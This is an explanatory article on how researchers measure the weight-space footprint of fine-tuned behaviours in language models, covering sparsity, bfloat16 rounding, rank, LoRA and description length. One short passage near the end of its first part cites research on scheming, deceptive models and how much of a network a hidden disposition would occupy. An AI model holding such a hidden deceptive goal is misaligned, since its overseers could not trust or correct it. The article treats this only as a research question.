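# Measuring the Footprint of a Learned Behavior in Weight Space

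## What is the footprint of a learned behavior, and why measure it?

A neural network computes its output from its input using a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. Developers can train a finished network further, for example so that a language model follows instructions or solves mathematics problems it used to get wrong. This changes the weights, and the size of the change is the footprint of the new behavior. Researchers measure that size in at least four ways: the number of weights that changed, the rank of the change, the intrinsic dimension of the fine-tuning, and the description length of the edit. These measures can differ by many orders of magnitude for the same change, so saying that a behavior has a small footprint means little without specifying the measure.

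### Weights, training and the weight change

Most of a network's weights sit in matrices, or rectangular tables of numbers. A typical layer receives a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix and passes on the resulting list. If the incoming list has d_in entries and the outgoing list has d_out, the matrix has d_out rows and d_in columns. Each entry in the matrix sets how strongly one incoming number affects one outgoing number. A language model has dozens of layers with several matrices in each, and all their entries can be joined into one long list. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, that list has 7,615,487,488 numbers.

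A model's weights get their first useful values in pre-training, when the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large amount of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model on far less data to produce particular behavior. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies example answers, and training raises the probability that the model gives to each token in them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that receive a reward. The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when a program determines the reward by checking the answer, for instance against the known solution to a math problem. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for fine-tuning open language models. *Tulu 3* adapts the usual procedure for learning from human feedback by replacing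 the network that predicts how people would rate an answer with a verification function.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, write the two training rules in a form that makes them easy to compare. For a problem x and an answer y consisting of the tokens y_1, y_2 and so on, SFT minimizes

−Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t),

where π_θ is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to the next token. The reinforcement-learning rule works on the same log-probabilities, except that the model itself has produced y, and the reward R(y) multiplies the adjustment. So an SFT example specifies every token of an answer, while a checking program may return only a yes or a no.

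Either way the outcome is a new list of weights. Write θ0 for the weights of the base model, meaning the network before the training that adds the behavior, and θ1 for the weights afterwards. The weight change is

Δ = θ1 − θ0,

a list exactly as long as the model's own, with a zero wherever a weight stayed put. The part of Δ that belongs to a single matrix W is again a matrix of the same shape, ΔW. "Base model" is a relative term here. The network may be fresh from pre-training, or it may have several rounds of fine-tuning behind it already.

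### Rank, and the LoRA adapter

Suppose that the change to one small matrix came out as

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 12 |

All nine entries changed, but each row is a multiple of (2, 1, 4), so the table is the product of one column, (1, 2, 3), and one row, (2, 1, 4). The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it, which here is 1. In the network, the change therefore responds to an input (x1, x2, x3) only through the number 2x1 + x2 + 4x3, and it always pushes the output along the same line, (1, 2, 3). Changing the 12 to 13 would raise the rank to 2, because the last row would no longer be a multiple of the others. A table of the same size with 1s down the diagonal and 0s elsewhere has only three non-zero entries, but its rank is 3, the highest possible.

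Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, built a training method on this idea. They guessed that the change a model needs in order to adapt to a task has low rank, and they forced it to. Low-rank adaptation freezes the original matrix W0 and adds a trainable product to it:

W = W0 + BA,

where B has d_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns. Training adjusts only A and B. Because B starts at zero, the network begins as an exact copy of the base model, and the product BA can never exceed rank r. This pair of matrices is a LoRA adapter, and it has r(d_in + d_out) trainable parameters.

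The saving grows with the size of the matrix. In GPT-3, the 175-billion-weight OpenAI model on which Hu and colleagues tested the method, an attention matrix measures 12,288 by 12,288 and holds about 151 million weights. A rank-1 adapter for that matrix has 24,576, and Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was enough for their tasks. The count for a whole model is the sum over every matrix. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, puts this total at about 3 million parameters at rank 1 for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. After training, the developer can add BA into W0 and discard the adapter. In the GPT-3 example, the 24,576 trained numbers may then have changed all 151 million entries of the matrix.

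### Four measures of one change

The question "how big was the change?" therefore has at least these answers:

- The changed-parameter count is the number of weights whose stored value differs before and after fine-tuning. Researchers often quote its complement, update sparsity, the fraction of weights that did not change.
- The rank of the weight change is the number of independent directions in each ΔW. There is one such figure for every matrix, so a figure for a whole model is usually an average.
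- The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of trainable coordinates with which fine-tuning still reaches a stated share of full performance. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, set the share at 90 percent.
- The description length is the number of bits it takes to specify the edit to a receiver who already holds the base model.

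Researchers could correctly describe the same edit as tiny or enormous, depending on whether they count trained parameters or changed weights. Morris and colleagues compared ways of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics by reinforcement learning. Full fine-tuning adjusts all 7,615,487,488 parameters, and LoRA adjusts more than a million. With a still more compressed adapter, they trained only 13 parameters, nearly 600 million times fewer than full fine-tuning, and came within five percent of its performance on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. But those 13 parameters can change billions of weights, because fixed matrices spread their values across the layers of the network.

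### The change a run made and the smallest change that would do

The realized footprint is measured from Δ, the change that one particular training run made to the weights. The minimal footprint is the size of the smallest change of a specified kind that produces the behavior. There is no reason to expect the two to be close. Ordinary training adjusts all the weights at once and does not reward small changes, so Δ also includes whatever else the model learned from the data and any drift that did not affect the behavior.

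In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of publicly released models before and after reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek Math 7B, the update matrices had, on average, 99.4 percent of the highest rank their shape allows. Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning and found that rank-1 adapters did as well as full fine-tuning. These results come from different models, but they would be compatible even if they came from the same one, because the rank that unconstrained training produces can be higher than a rank that is enough.

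Papers usually report the count and the rank in the realized sense, because anyone with both sets of weights can compute them from the difference. Intrinsic dimension is minimal by definition. Description length can be realized, if one compresses the Δ that a training run produced, or minimal, if one looks for the shortest instructions of any kind that make the base model show the behavior.

Minimal footprints are harder to measure because finding one requires a search, which can miss the smallest change. Any change that produces the behavior proves that the minimal footprint is no larger than that change. Proving that it is no smaller would require ruling out every smaller change, which is infeasible for networks of this size, so published minimal footprints are upper bounds. Aghajanyan and colleagues treat their figures this way, and think the true dimension is likely much lower because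 they tried only random projections of one convenient type. For the shortest instructions, the obstacle is theoretical. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, and show that no general procedure can compute this length.

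They also depend on the performance threshold the experimenter chooses. If full fine-tuning reaches 85 percent accuracy, a threshold of 90 percent of that is only 76.5 percent accuracy, and the last few points may add far more to the footprint than all the rest.

### The base model in every footprint

All of these figures are relative to the base model θ0. If the base model already shows the behavior, the minimal footprint is zero on any measure, however complex the behavior is. Otherwise, footprints tend to shrink as the base model improves. Aghajanyan and colleagues pre-trained the language model RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six language tasks after every 10,000 updates, up to 200,000. The intrinsic dimension fell steadily, although pre-training used no data from those tasks.

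Vergara-Browne and colleagues found much the same when measuring in bits. They looked for short programs that score well on GSM8K when given a model's weights. With random weights in Olmo3-7B, an open model, nothing they tried scored above 1.1 percent. With the pre-trained weights, the best score was 67.6 percent, which took a program of about 5 × 10^6 bits (some 600 kilobytes). With the post-trained weights, which include the developers' own fine-tuning, programs longer than about 10^4 bits (little more than a kilobyte) brought hardly any further gain. That fine-tuning had included GSM8K's training data, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues concede that this may explain part of the drop in program length. This also illustrates how the measurement depends on the starting weights, since it doesn't count the bits that earlier training had already put into them.

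Their notation shows what a small footprint leaves undecided. Let C(T_δ) be the length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on task T with no model to draw on, and C(T_δ | θ) the length of the shortest one that can use the weights θ. The information that the model holds about the task is the difference,

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ).

A description length measured from the base model estimates only C(T_δ | θ). It can be low because the task is simple, in which case C(T_δ) is also low, or because the task is complex but the base model already held nearly everything the task requires. Telling these cases apart requires C(T_δ), which Vergara-Browne and colleagues had no workable way to estimate. Performance before training does not distinguish them either. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) distinguish eliciting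 a capability that a model already has from teaching it a new one, and point out that both can start from the same score because a latent capability may look just like an absent one.

The footprint also depends on the model family, so the figure of 13 parameters reflects properties of Qwen2.5 as well as of mathematics. Morris and colleagues report that Llama models needed around ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach equivalent performance. Thinking Machines ran its main mathematics experiments on Llama because Qwen's pre-training had included data that improves mathematical performance, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds.

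### What rests on the measurement

Claims that a behavior is "small", "cheap" or "superficial" rest on its footprint, and people draw practical conclusions from them. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a language model learns almost all it knows in pre-training, and later training mainly selects a manner of answering. Its supporters have pointed to how few examples, or how few changed parameters, are enough to adapt a model. In a 2025 critique that Vergara-Browne and colleagues discuss, Chen and colleagues counted as superficial only what retraining the output layer could achieve, and concluded that reasoning was more than that. The two sides disagree at least partly about how to measure superficiality. For safety, the question is often who could make the change. Donoway and colleagues note that people with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a latent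 capability, whereas a capability that has to be taught is harder for them to get. Footprints also matter in arguments about how much of a network a hidden disposition would occupy. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks how many parameters a deceptive model might save by having a simpler goal, but leaves open exactly how to measure this.

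## How many weights does fine-tuning change?

The changed-parameter count is the simplest of the four measures. Researchers usually report it as update sparsity, the share of weights that stayed the same. Sparsity here describes the change rather than the model, so a network with no zero weights can still receive a very sparse update.

Counting the weights that fine-tuning changes requires a rule for when two values differ. Under bitwise equality, a weight has changed if any bit of its stored value has. An absolute tolerance ignores differences below a fixed size, such as 0.00001. A relative tolerance ignores differences below a fixed fraction of the weight's value, such as one thousandth. The choice of rule can change the count greatly. In one published model, it moves the share of weights counted as unchanged from 52 percent to 81 percent.

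### Sparse updates from reinforcement learning

Mukherjee and colleagues compared released models, counting a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning had left between 68.5 percent (DeepSeek Math 7B) and 96.0 percent of the weights unchanged, which they summarize as an update to roughly 5 to 30 percent of the model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pre-training into more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, kept 86.0 percent of its weights. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged.

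Their category of reinforcement learning is broad enough to include methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers rather than on answers it generates itself. DPO left 81.4 percent of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model and 95.2 percent in the 70-billion-parameter one. The headline range excludes a model in their appendix, trained with another preference method, in which only 53.2 percent of the weights stayed the same.

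The changes were spread across the layers, and nearly every matrix had a similar share of changed weights. The updates had almost full rank, although they were sparse. Only the layer-normalization weights, which rescale the numbers passing between layers, hardly changed.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to the training data, arguing that few weights have to change when the examples resemble what the model already writes. They found that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left about 90 percent of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7 percent unchanged. A penalty for drifting from the starting model made almost no difference (69.8 percent of weights were unchanged with it, 68.8 percent without).

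They then tested whether training only the changed weights was enough. They ran a full training, recorded which weights had changed, and went back to the same starting model. The second run used the same data and settings but set the gradient to zero for every weight outside the recorded set. (A weight's gradient is the rate at which the training objective changes as that weight changes.) With DPO, the restricted run averaged 41.9 on five reasoning and knowledge tests, and the full run averaged 40.3. With PRIME, a method that also rewards intermediate steps of a solution, the restricted run scored 72.2 on a mathematics test and the full run scored 69.8.

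The two runs also ended close together in weight space. At the usual tolerance, 94.0 percent of the weights matched for DPO and 90.5 percent for PRIME, and all of them matched at a tolerance of 0.0001. Most of these matches were guaranteed, because weights outside the recorded set kept their starting values in both models, so all the mismatches are inside the set. If the set held about a quarter of the weights, as it does in the released DPO and PRIME models under a near-exact count, roughly a quarter of the trained weights for DPO and two fifths for PRIME ended at different values. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training those weights alone is sufficient, but weaker evidence that it recovers the same solution.

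### How bfloat16 hides a small step

Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format: one bit for the sign, eight for the power of two and seven for the fraction. The format covers a very wide range of sizes but can represent only a limited set of values within it. The rounding works as follows for a weight of 0.02.

1. The weight lies between two powers of two, 0.015625 and 0.03125.
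2. Seven fraction bits divide that interval into 128 equal parts, so neighboring stored values are about 0.00012 apart.
3. The stored value closest to 0.02 is 0.0200195. The next ones down and up are 0.0198975 and 0.0201416.
4. A training step of 0.000003 takes the weight to 0.0200225. The closest stored value is still 0.0200195, so the step is invisible.
5. The stored value changes only once the weight has moved more than half a spacing, about 0.00006. That takes about 20 steps in the same direction.

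A step of this size is typical. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained with a learning rate of 0.000003, and the learning rate roughly is the step size under Adam, the standard optimizer. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running measure of the gradient's size. A large gradient therefore produces about the same step as a small one. Miahi and Belilovsky prove that the step cannot exceed

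η √((1 − β1) / (1 − β2)),

where η is the learning rate and β1 and β2 set how slowly the two running averages forget. With common default settings the bound is ten times the learning rate, and in ordinary training the step stays near η.

If a training program keeps its weights only in bfloat16, rounding discards any step too small to change the rounded value, and the next step starts from the same place. A weight of 0.02 could receive thousands of such steps and never move. Mixed-precision training, the usual arrangement, keeps a master copy of the weights in 32-bit numbers and rounds it to bfloat16 each time the model computes an output. Near 0.02, neighboring 32-bit values are only about 0.000000002 apart, so the master copy records every step, and the bfloat16 copy changes to its next value once enough steps have added up.

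Small weights change sooner because the spacing shrinks with the weight. The same step would immediately change a weight of 0.0005. But few weights are that small. In the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky examined, the median weight size ranged from about 0.010 to 0.018, and 95 to 98 percent of weights were above 0.00077, the approximate size below which a typical step changes the stored value.

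### One step and a whole run

Given these numbers, a single step should leave nearly all bfloat16 weights unchanged, and it does. Miahi and Belilovsky trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 400 steps each. At every step, about 99 percent of the gradients were non-zero, yet about 99 percent of the weights kept the same bfloat16 value. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports similar results for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters: the share of weights changing per step soon fell below 1 percent and stayed there for 800 steps.

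In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning and compared its weights before and after each update. They counted the same changes in four number formats, which showed how the format affects the count.

| Number format | Weights changed per update |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.46% |
| FP16 (ten fraction bits) | 2.43% |
| bfloat16 (seven fraction bits) | 0.61% |
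| FP8 (an 8-bit format) | 0.07% |

Every row describes the same training run, so the changed-parameter count varies more than a thousandfold only because the weights are written down differently.

Per-step figures don't show how many weights differ at the end of a run. If a different 1 percent changed at each of 400 steps, every weight could change four times. The total stays lower because many of the same weights change repeatedly. By the tenth update that Hu, Zhao and colleagues tracked, 72 to 77 percent of the positions that changed had changed before. A weight can also return to its starting value. So a per-step sparsity of 99 percent is compatible with a whole-run sparsity of 86 percent or 40 percent, and only whole-run figures measure the footprint of the behavior. Per-step figures matter mainly to engineers who send each update over a network.

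### Counting the same models again

A fixed tolerance can also miss real changes, because bfloat16 values are closer together near zero. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighboring values are less than 0.00001 apart, so a tolerance of 0.00001 can count a change in the stored number as no change. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002. This tolerance counts the weight as unchanged, although it has moved by about 134 times the spacing between neighboring values. For models already stored in bfloat16, this error can only make an update look sparser than it is.

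Zhu and colleagues used a relative tolerance instead, counting a weight as unchanged if its old and new values differed by no more than a thousandth of the larger one. Two different bfloat16 values always differ by more than 1/256 of the larger, apart from a few extremely small numbers, so this rule gives the same answer as bitwise equality. They found that 36 to 92 percent of weights were unchanged after RLVR, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning still changed fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, although it changed well over half of them in some models.

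Some models have counts under both kinds of rule. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated their count with a tolerance of 0.00000001, which is close to exact. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, counted two of Zhu and colleagues' models with the old tolerance of 0.00001.

| Model and training method | Unchanged, exact or nearly exact rule | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
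| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B (PPO) | 52.5% | 80.8% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Eurus 7B (KTO) | 71.8% | 96.0% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Tulu 3 70B (DPO) | 87.6% | 95.2% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| DeepSeek Math 7B (GRPO) | 68.1% | 68.5% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| DeepCoder 1.5B (GRPO) | 45.5% | 70.3% | Zhu and colleagues; Wu and colleagues |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B (GRPO) | 53.8% | 77.4% | Zhu and colleagues; Wu and colleagues |

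The choice of rule hardly matters for DeepSeek Math, but for Eurus it raises the share of changed weights from 4 percent to 28 percent. An exact rule is clearly better for counting changed parameters, since the count is supposed to include every weight whose stored value differs. It also makes the effect of training length easier to see. Two models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter base as DeepCoder and DeepScaleR, but with much longer reinforcement learning, kept only 38.4 and 36.3 percent of their weights unchanged.

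### Subnetwork, rounding or bias

There are three explanations of why reinforcement learning leaves so many stored weights alone, and they make different predictions.

The weights that look untouched in fine-tuning checkpoints probably did move, but by less than bfloat16 can record. From the saved checkpoints of a PRIME run, Mukherjee and colleagues estimated that 72 percent of the weights never received an update, 8 percent received updates that cancelled out, and 20 percent made up a trained subnetwork. If fine-tuning trained only that subnetwork, most gradients would be zero and the sparsity would remain in a finer number format. But almost all gradients are non-zero, and almost all of Hu, Zhao and colleagues' 32-bit weights change.

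Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate so that more steps would be large enough to register. They report that the sparsity largely disappeared, though they give no figures. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained with 32-bit numbers throughout. Miahi and Belilovsky say this eliminated the sparsity, while Zhu and colleagues say the sparsity mostly vanished and add that performance on the task did not improve. So two runs can learn a task about equally well while one changes a minority of its stored weights and the other changes nearly all of them.

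The subnetwork explanation is still right that the changes visible in bfloat16 are sufficient for the new behavior, however they came about. A released bfloat16 model has the behavior and differs from its base model only in the weights that visibly changed. The number of those weights is therefore an upper bound on the minimal footprint, and the 32-bit result does not weaken that bound.

The sparsity depends on the number format, the learning rate and the size of the weights, as it should if it is instead a rounding effect. Miahi and Belilovsky saw the effect of the learning rate within a run. As the rate rose from zero over the first 20 steps, per-step sparsity fell from nearly 100 percent to its lowest point, then recovered once the rate was constant. The learning rate may also explain part of the gap between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, since developers usually choose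 lower rates for reinforcement learning to keep it stable.

However, rounding suppresses steps that would have contributed to training. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training applied directly to bfloat16 weights needs a higher learning rate to make up for the suppressed steps.

Zhu and colleagues object that rounding alone cannot explain the sparsity. Their training software accumulates small steps in 32-bit numbers, so repeated steps in one direction would eventually change the rounded weight. At their learning rate of 0.000001, a thousand such steps would move a weight by 0.001, about eight times the spacing between rounded values near 0.02. They conclude that reinforcement learning must have a persistent bias in which weights it changes most, and that rounding makes this bias visible as sparsity.

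They explain this bias with what they call the Three-Gate Theory:

- **KL anchor.** In reinforcement learning the model trains on its own answers, so each step changes its output probabilities only slightly. If K is a limit on that change, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new probabilities, and μ is the least sensitivity of the outputs to a movement of the weights, then the length of the step is at most about √(2K/μ). Zhu and colleagues argue that this limit exists even without an explicit KL penalty, which would fit Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that removing the penalty hardly affects sparsity.
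- **Model geometry.** A limit on length does not determine where the step goes. Pre-training has given the weight matrices a few dominant directions, to which the outputs are very sensitive, and the theory holds that small steps go mostly elsewhere.
- **Precision.** Bfloat16 hides whatever is smaller than half a spacing, which leaves only the larger movements visible.

The main evidence for the bias is that separate runs change many of the same positions. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that different teams had trained from one base model using different data and algorithms. For each pair, they divided the number of positions changed in both models by the number changed in either. In the layer they report, the average ratio was between 0.55 and 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changed positions formed stripes along rows or columns,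 and these stripes appeared early in a run and persisted. Mukherjee and colleagues had found a similar overlap when they repeated a DPO run with a new random seed. About 60 percent of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37 percent expected by chance.

This evidence is solid, but rounding would produce some of it even without any bias in the training. Every run from the same base model starts with the same small weights, and an update that changes a small weight can be lost to rounding in a large one. Zhu and colleagues found that the changed positions include more small weights than chance would predict. They also found that the changes avoid "principal" weights, the ones with the largest values after a matrix has been reduced to its dominant directions. But principal weights will often be large, so rounding would tend to hide changes there too. Comparing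 overlap only among weights of similar size would help separate the effect of rounding from any bias in the training.

The 32-bit accumulation also does not rule out rounding as firmly as Zhu and colleagues suggest. If the updates to a weight vary randomly in direction, its distance from its starting value grows with the square root of the number of steps. After a thousand steps at their learning rate, that distance would typically be about 0.00003, half of what a weight of 0.02 needs to change its stored value. High sparsity at the end of a run therefore requires only that the updates to most weights lack a consistent direction.

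Better evidence for the bias comes from intervening on the weights. Zhu and colleagues report that the overlap fell to chance in layers whose weights they had rotated without changing what the network computes. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model while freezing different parts of it. After 320 steps, full training averaged 57.4 percent on four mathematics tests. Training only the principal half of the weights gave 53.8, and training only the other half gave 55.4. The choice of which weights to train therefore does seem to matter, though not very much. Training a random 74 percent of the weights gave 55.3, so the success of Mukherjee and colleagues' restricted runs does not by itself show that their subnetwork is special. Their subnetwork was much smaller, though, and the fair comparison would be a random set of the same size.

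Runs that change the same positions can still change them differently. Wu and colleagues compared pairs of models trained by reinforcement learning from a common base and found that, in nearly every layer, the two weight changes were almost orthogonal, so knowing the direction of one barely helps predict the direction of the other. Averaging such models also made them worse at grade-school mathematics. The shared positions therefore seem more like a set of weights that are easy to change visibly, and that different runs use differently, than like one circuit that every run adjusts in the same way.

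## What does the rank of the weight change measure?

Counting changed parameters treats every weight separately. Rank describes how the changes within a matrix are related, for instance whether all the rows change in one shared pattern or each changes in its own way. But researchers use "rank" for at least five different quantities, whose values for the same matrix can range from about 1 to several thousand.

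### Singular values

The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into rank-1 pieces and orders them by strength:

ΔW = σ1 u1 v1ᵀ + σ2 u2 v2ᵀ + σ3 u3 v3ᵀ + …

Each v is a direction in the layer's input and each u is a direction in its output (the ᵀ turns a column into a row). All have length 1. The v's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u's. The singular value σ is the strength of a piece. For an input of length 1 along v1, the weight change shifts the output by σ1 along u1. The rank-1 table built earlier from the column (1, 2, 3) and the row (2, 1, 4) has a single non-zero singular value, about 17.1, which is the length of the column times the length of the row.

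The squared norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries, which equals σ1² + σ2² + σ3² + ⋯. We can therefore calculate what share of a change lies in its strongest directions. Keeping only the first k pieces gives the rank-k matrix closest to the original.

### Five quantities called rank

Suppose the change to an 8-by-8 matrix has the singular values 10, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.01 and 0.01.

| Quantity | How to compute it | Result |
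|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | Count the singular values that are not zero | 8 |
| Rank above a threshold | Count those above a chosen size, here 0.1 | 6 |
| Directions holding 95% of the squared norm | Add up squares from the largest until they reach 95% of the total | 2 |
| Stable rank | Divide the squared norm by σ1² | 1.3 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | Divide each σ by their sum to get shares p, then take exp(−Σ p ln p) | 3.7 |

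Two directions are enough to reach the 95 percent mark because they contribute 100 + 25 = 125 of the total of 129. Stable rank depends only on how the largest singular value compares with the total, so it stays low whenever one direction dominates. The effective rank would be 8 if all eight values were equal, and it falls as they become less equal. Papers use the term "effective rank" for different measures. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the 95 percent count, while *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the entropy-based quantity.

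### Why exact rank says little about stored weights

Rounding alone can give a rank-1 change full rank. In this example, the intended change to nine bfloat16 weights near 0.02 is the same rank-1 table with every entry divided by five. The entries are in units of the spacing between neighboring stored values.

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

A stored weight can only move by a whole number of spacings, so the change in the saved file is

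| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |

No row here is a linear combination of the other two, so the rank is 3, the highest possible. A third of the weights also appear unchanged. The singular values are about 3.36, 0.73 and 0.41, so the leading direction still holds 94 percent of the squared norm. Unlike the exact rank, the stable rank of 1.06 still reflects the dominance of that direction.

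The same thing happens in large matrices. The stored change is the intended change plus a matrix of rounding errors, and a matrix of irregular errors nearly always has full rank. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a rank-1 change that typically moves each weight by one spacing has a singular value of about 4,096 spacings. If the rounding errors are independent, their singular values range from near zero to only about 37 spacings, but exact rank counts all nonzero singular values equally. A developer who merges a rank-1 adapter into bfloat16 weights will therefore usually publish a full-rank change.

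Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changes a small subset of the weights, but that the updates have nearly full rank, meaning they span almost the whole available space. This correctly describes the stored matrices, but almost any irregular sparse change would also have nearly full rank. A random matrix with 4,096 rows usually has full rank once each row has about a dozen non-zero entries, and changing 5 percent of the weights gives each row about 205. The result does rule out storing these updates exactly as small adapters, but we can infer very little from it about how many patterns the training produced.

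### What sets the rank of a real update

Counting the directions that hold most of the squared norm avoids part of this problem. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) reports this count for Llama-2-7B during continued pre-training on up to 20 billion tokens of code. At the first checkpoint, after 250 million tokens, holding 90 percent of the squared norm already took 10 to 100 times as many directions as a typical LoRA adapter has. The number grew with further training and was higher in the feed-forward layers than in the attention layers.

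A high count doesn't show that the model learned many things. In the matrix that Biderman and colleagues examined most closely, the singular values of the change fell off about as slowly as those of the pre-trained weights, which need around 2,000 of 4,096 directions to reach 90 percent. They note that adding weak random noise to a weight matrix can produce similar spectra, and they acknowledge that rebuilding a weight change may take more directions than the task needs.

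The variety of the training inputs also affects the rank. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is a rank-1 matrix, the outer product of the error signal at the layer's output and the layer's input vector. Training adds up many of these products, so a layer that receives only a few different inputs should get a low-rank change.

Oh and colleagues found a good example in robot-control models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The models start with random noise and refine it into a movement over several steps. One group of layers, the Timestep Modules, receives only the step number. In a model trained by reinforcement learning, more than 70 percent of the weights in these modules changed, but across the models they compared, only 6 to 30 directions held 95 percent of the change's squared norm. In the attention and feed-forward layers, fewer than 5 percent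 of the weights changed, and the change had high rank. The Timestep Modules therefore had a larger share of weights changed than the other layers, but a lower-rank change.

Ordinary imitation training produced changes in the Timestep Modules that spanned 250 to 650 directions. Imitation training draws step numbers from a continuous range, whereas reinforcement learning uses only the few that occur when the robot acts. When Oh and colleagues restricted imitation training to those same few steps, its updates also had low rank. The low rank therefore comes mainly from the inputs rather than from learning by reward. The low-rank changes were still important. On one benchmark, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 42.2 to 89.1 percent, and keeping only the changes to the Timestep Modules gave a success rate of 87.5 percent.

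The training objective can also lower the rank. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) tracks the leading direction's share of the squared norm, which is 1 divided by the stable rank, in the matrix that turns a language model's final state into a score for each token. One direction dominated at first under every reinforcement-learning method. Training gradually moved away from it when the method balanced rewards and penalties, but not when the method weighted failures more heavily. In the unbalanced runs, that direction pushed the scores of more than 99.9 percent of the vocabulary the same way, including tokens from languages irrelevant to the coding task. The direction therefore looks more like a side effect of unbalanced rewards than a compact skill.

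### How one direction can carry most of the gain

In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested how much of an update matters for reasoning. They decomposed each ΔW, kept only the strongest rank-1 component, scaled it up to the full update's norm, and added it to the base model. Across their reinforcement-learning runs, the resulting models reached on average about 99 percent of the fully trained models' accuracy.

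This is compatible with a nearly full-rank update. In a run with DAPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, the strongest piece had 19.3 percent of the update's norm before the enlargement, which is under 4 percent of its squared norm. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and 2,600 singular values of 1 has about these proportions. Its exact rank is 2,601, and it takes 2,466 directions to hold 95 percent of its squared norm, but one direction is ten times as strong as any other.

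The squared norm is also a poor guide to what a change does, because it treats all input directions as equally common. For an input x, the average squared change in the layer's output is

Σ σi² · average of (vi · x)²,

so a piece counts for more when the layer's actual inputs point along its v. If they often point along v1 and rarely along the others, the leading piece can produce most of the change in the output with a small share of the squared norm.

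Matching the full norm made the leading piece about five times as strong as training had left it, and Cai and colleagues found that performance levelled off at about 0.7 of that increased strength. They therefore found a direction that works when amplified, which is a result about the minimal footprint. This does not show that the rest of the update played no part during training, and several of the other strong directions also improved reasoning considerably when tested alone.

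Supervised fine-tuning gave very different results. Cai and colleagues take the difference as evidence that this dominance by one direction is characteristic of reinforcement learning, but their figures could also be interpreted another way.

| Training method | Average norm of the update | Leading piece's share of the norm | Accuracy with that piece alone, relative to full training |
|---|---|---|---|
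| Reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62.3% |
| Distillation on the model's own answers | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| Distillation on a stronger model's answers | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% |

Accuracy falls steadily as the update's norm rises, but it does not follow the leading piece's share. The score also includes what the base model could already do. The base model used for supervised fine-tuning scored 62 percent on a mathematics test after only a twentieth of a reinforcement-learning run, so a relative accuracy of 2.5 percent probably means the enlarged piece broke the model. Putting the whole norm of a large update into one direction is a much harsher intervention than doing the same with a tiny update. The comparison may therefore reflect the smaller size of reinforcement-learning updates as much as their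 greater simplicity.

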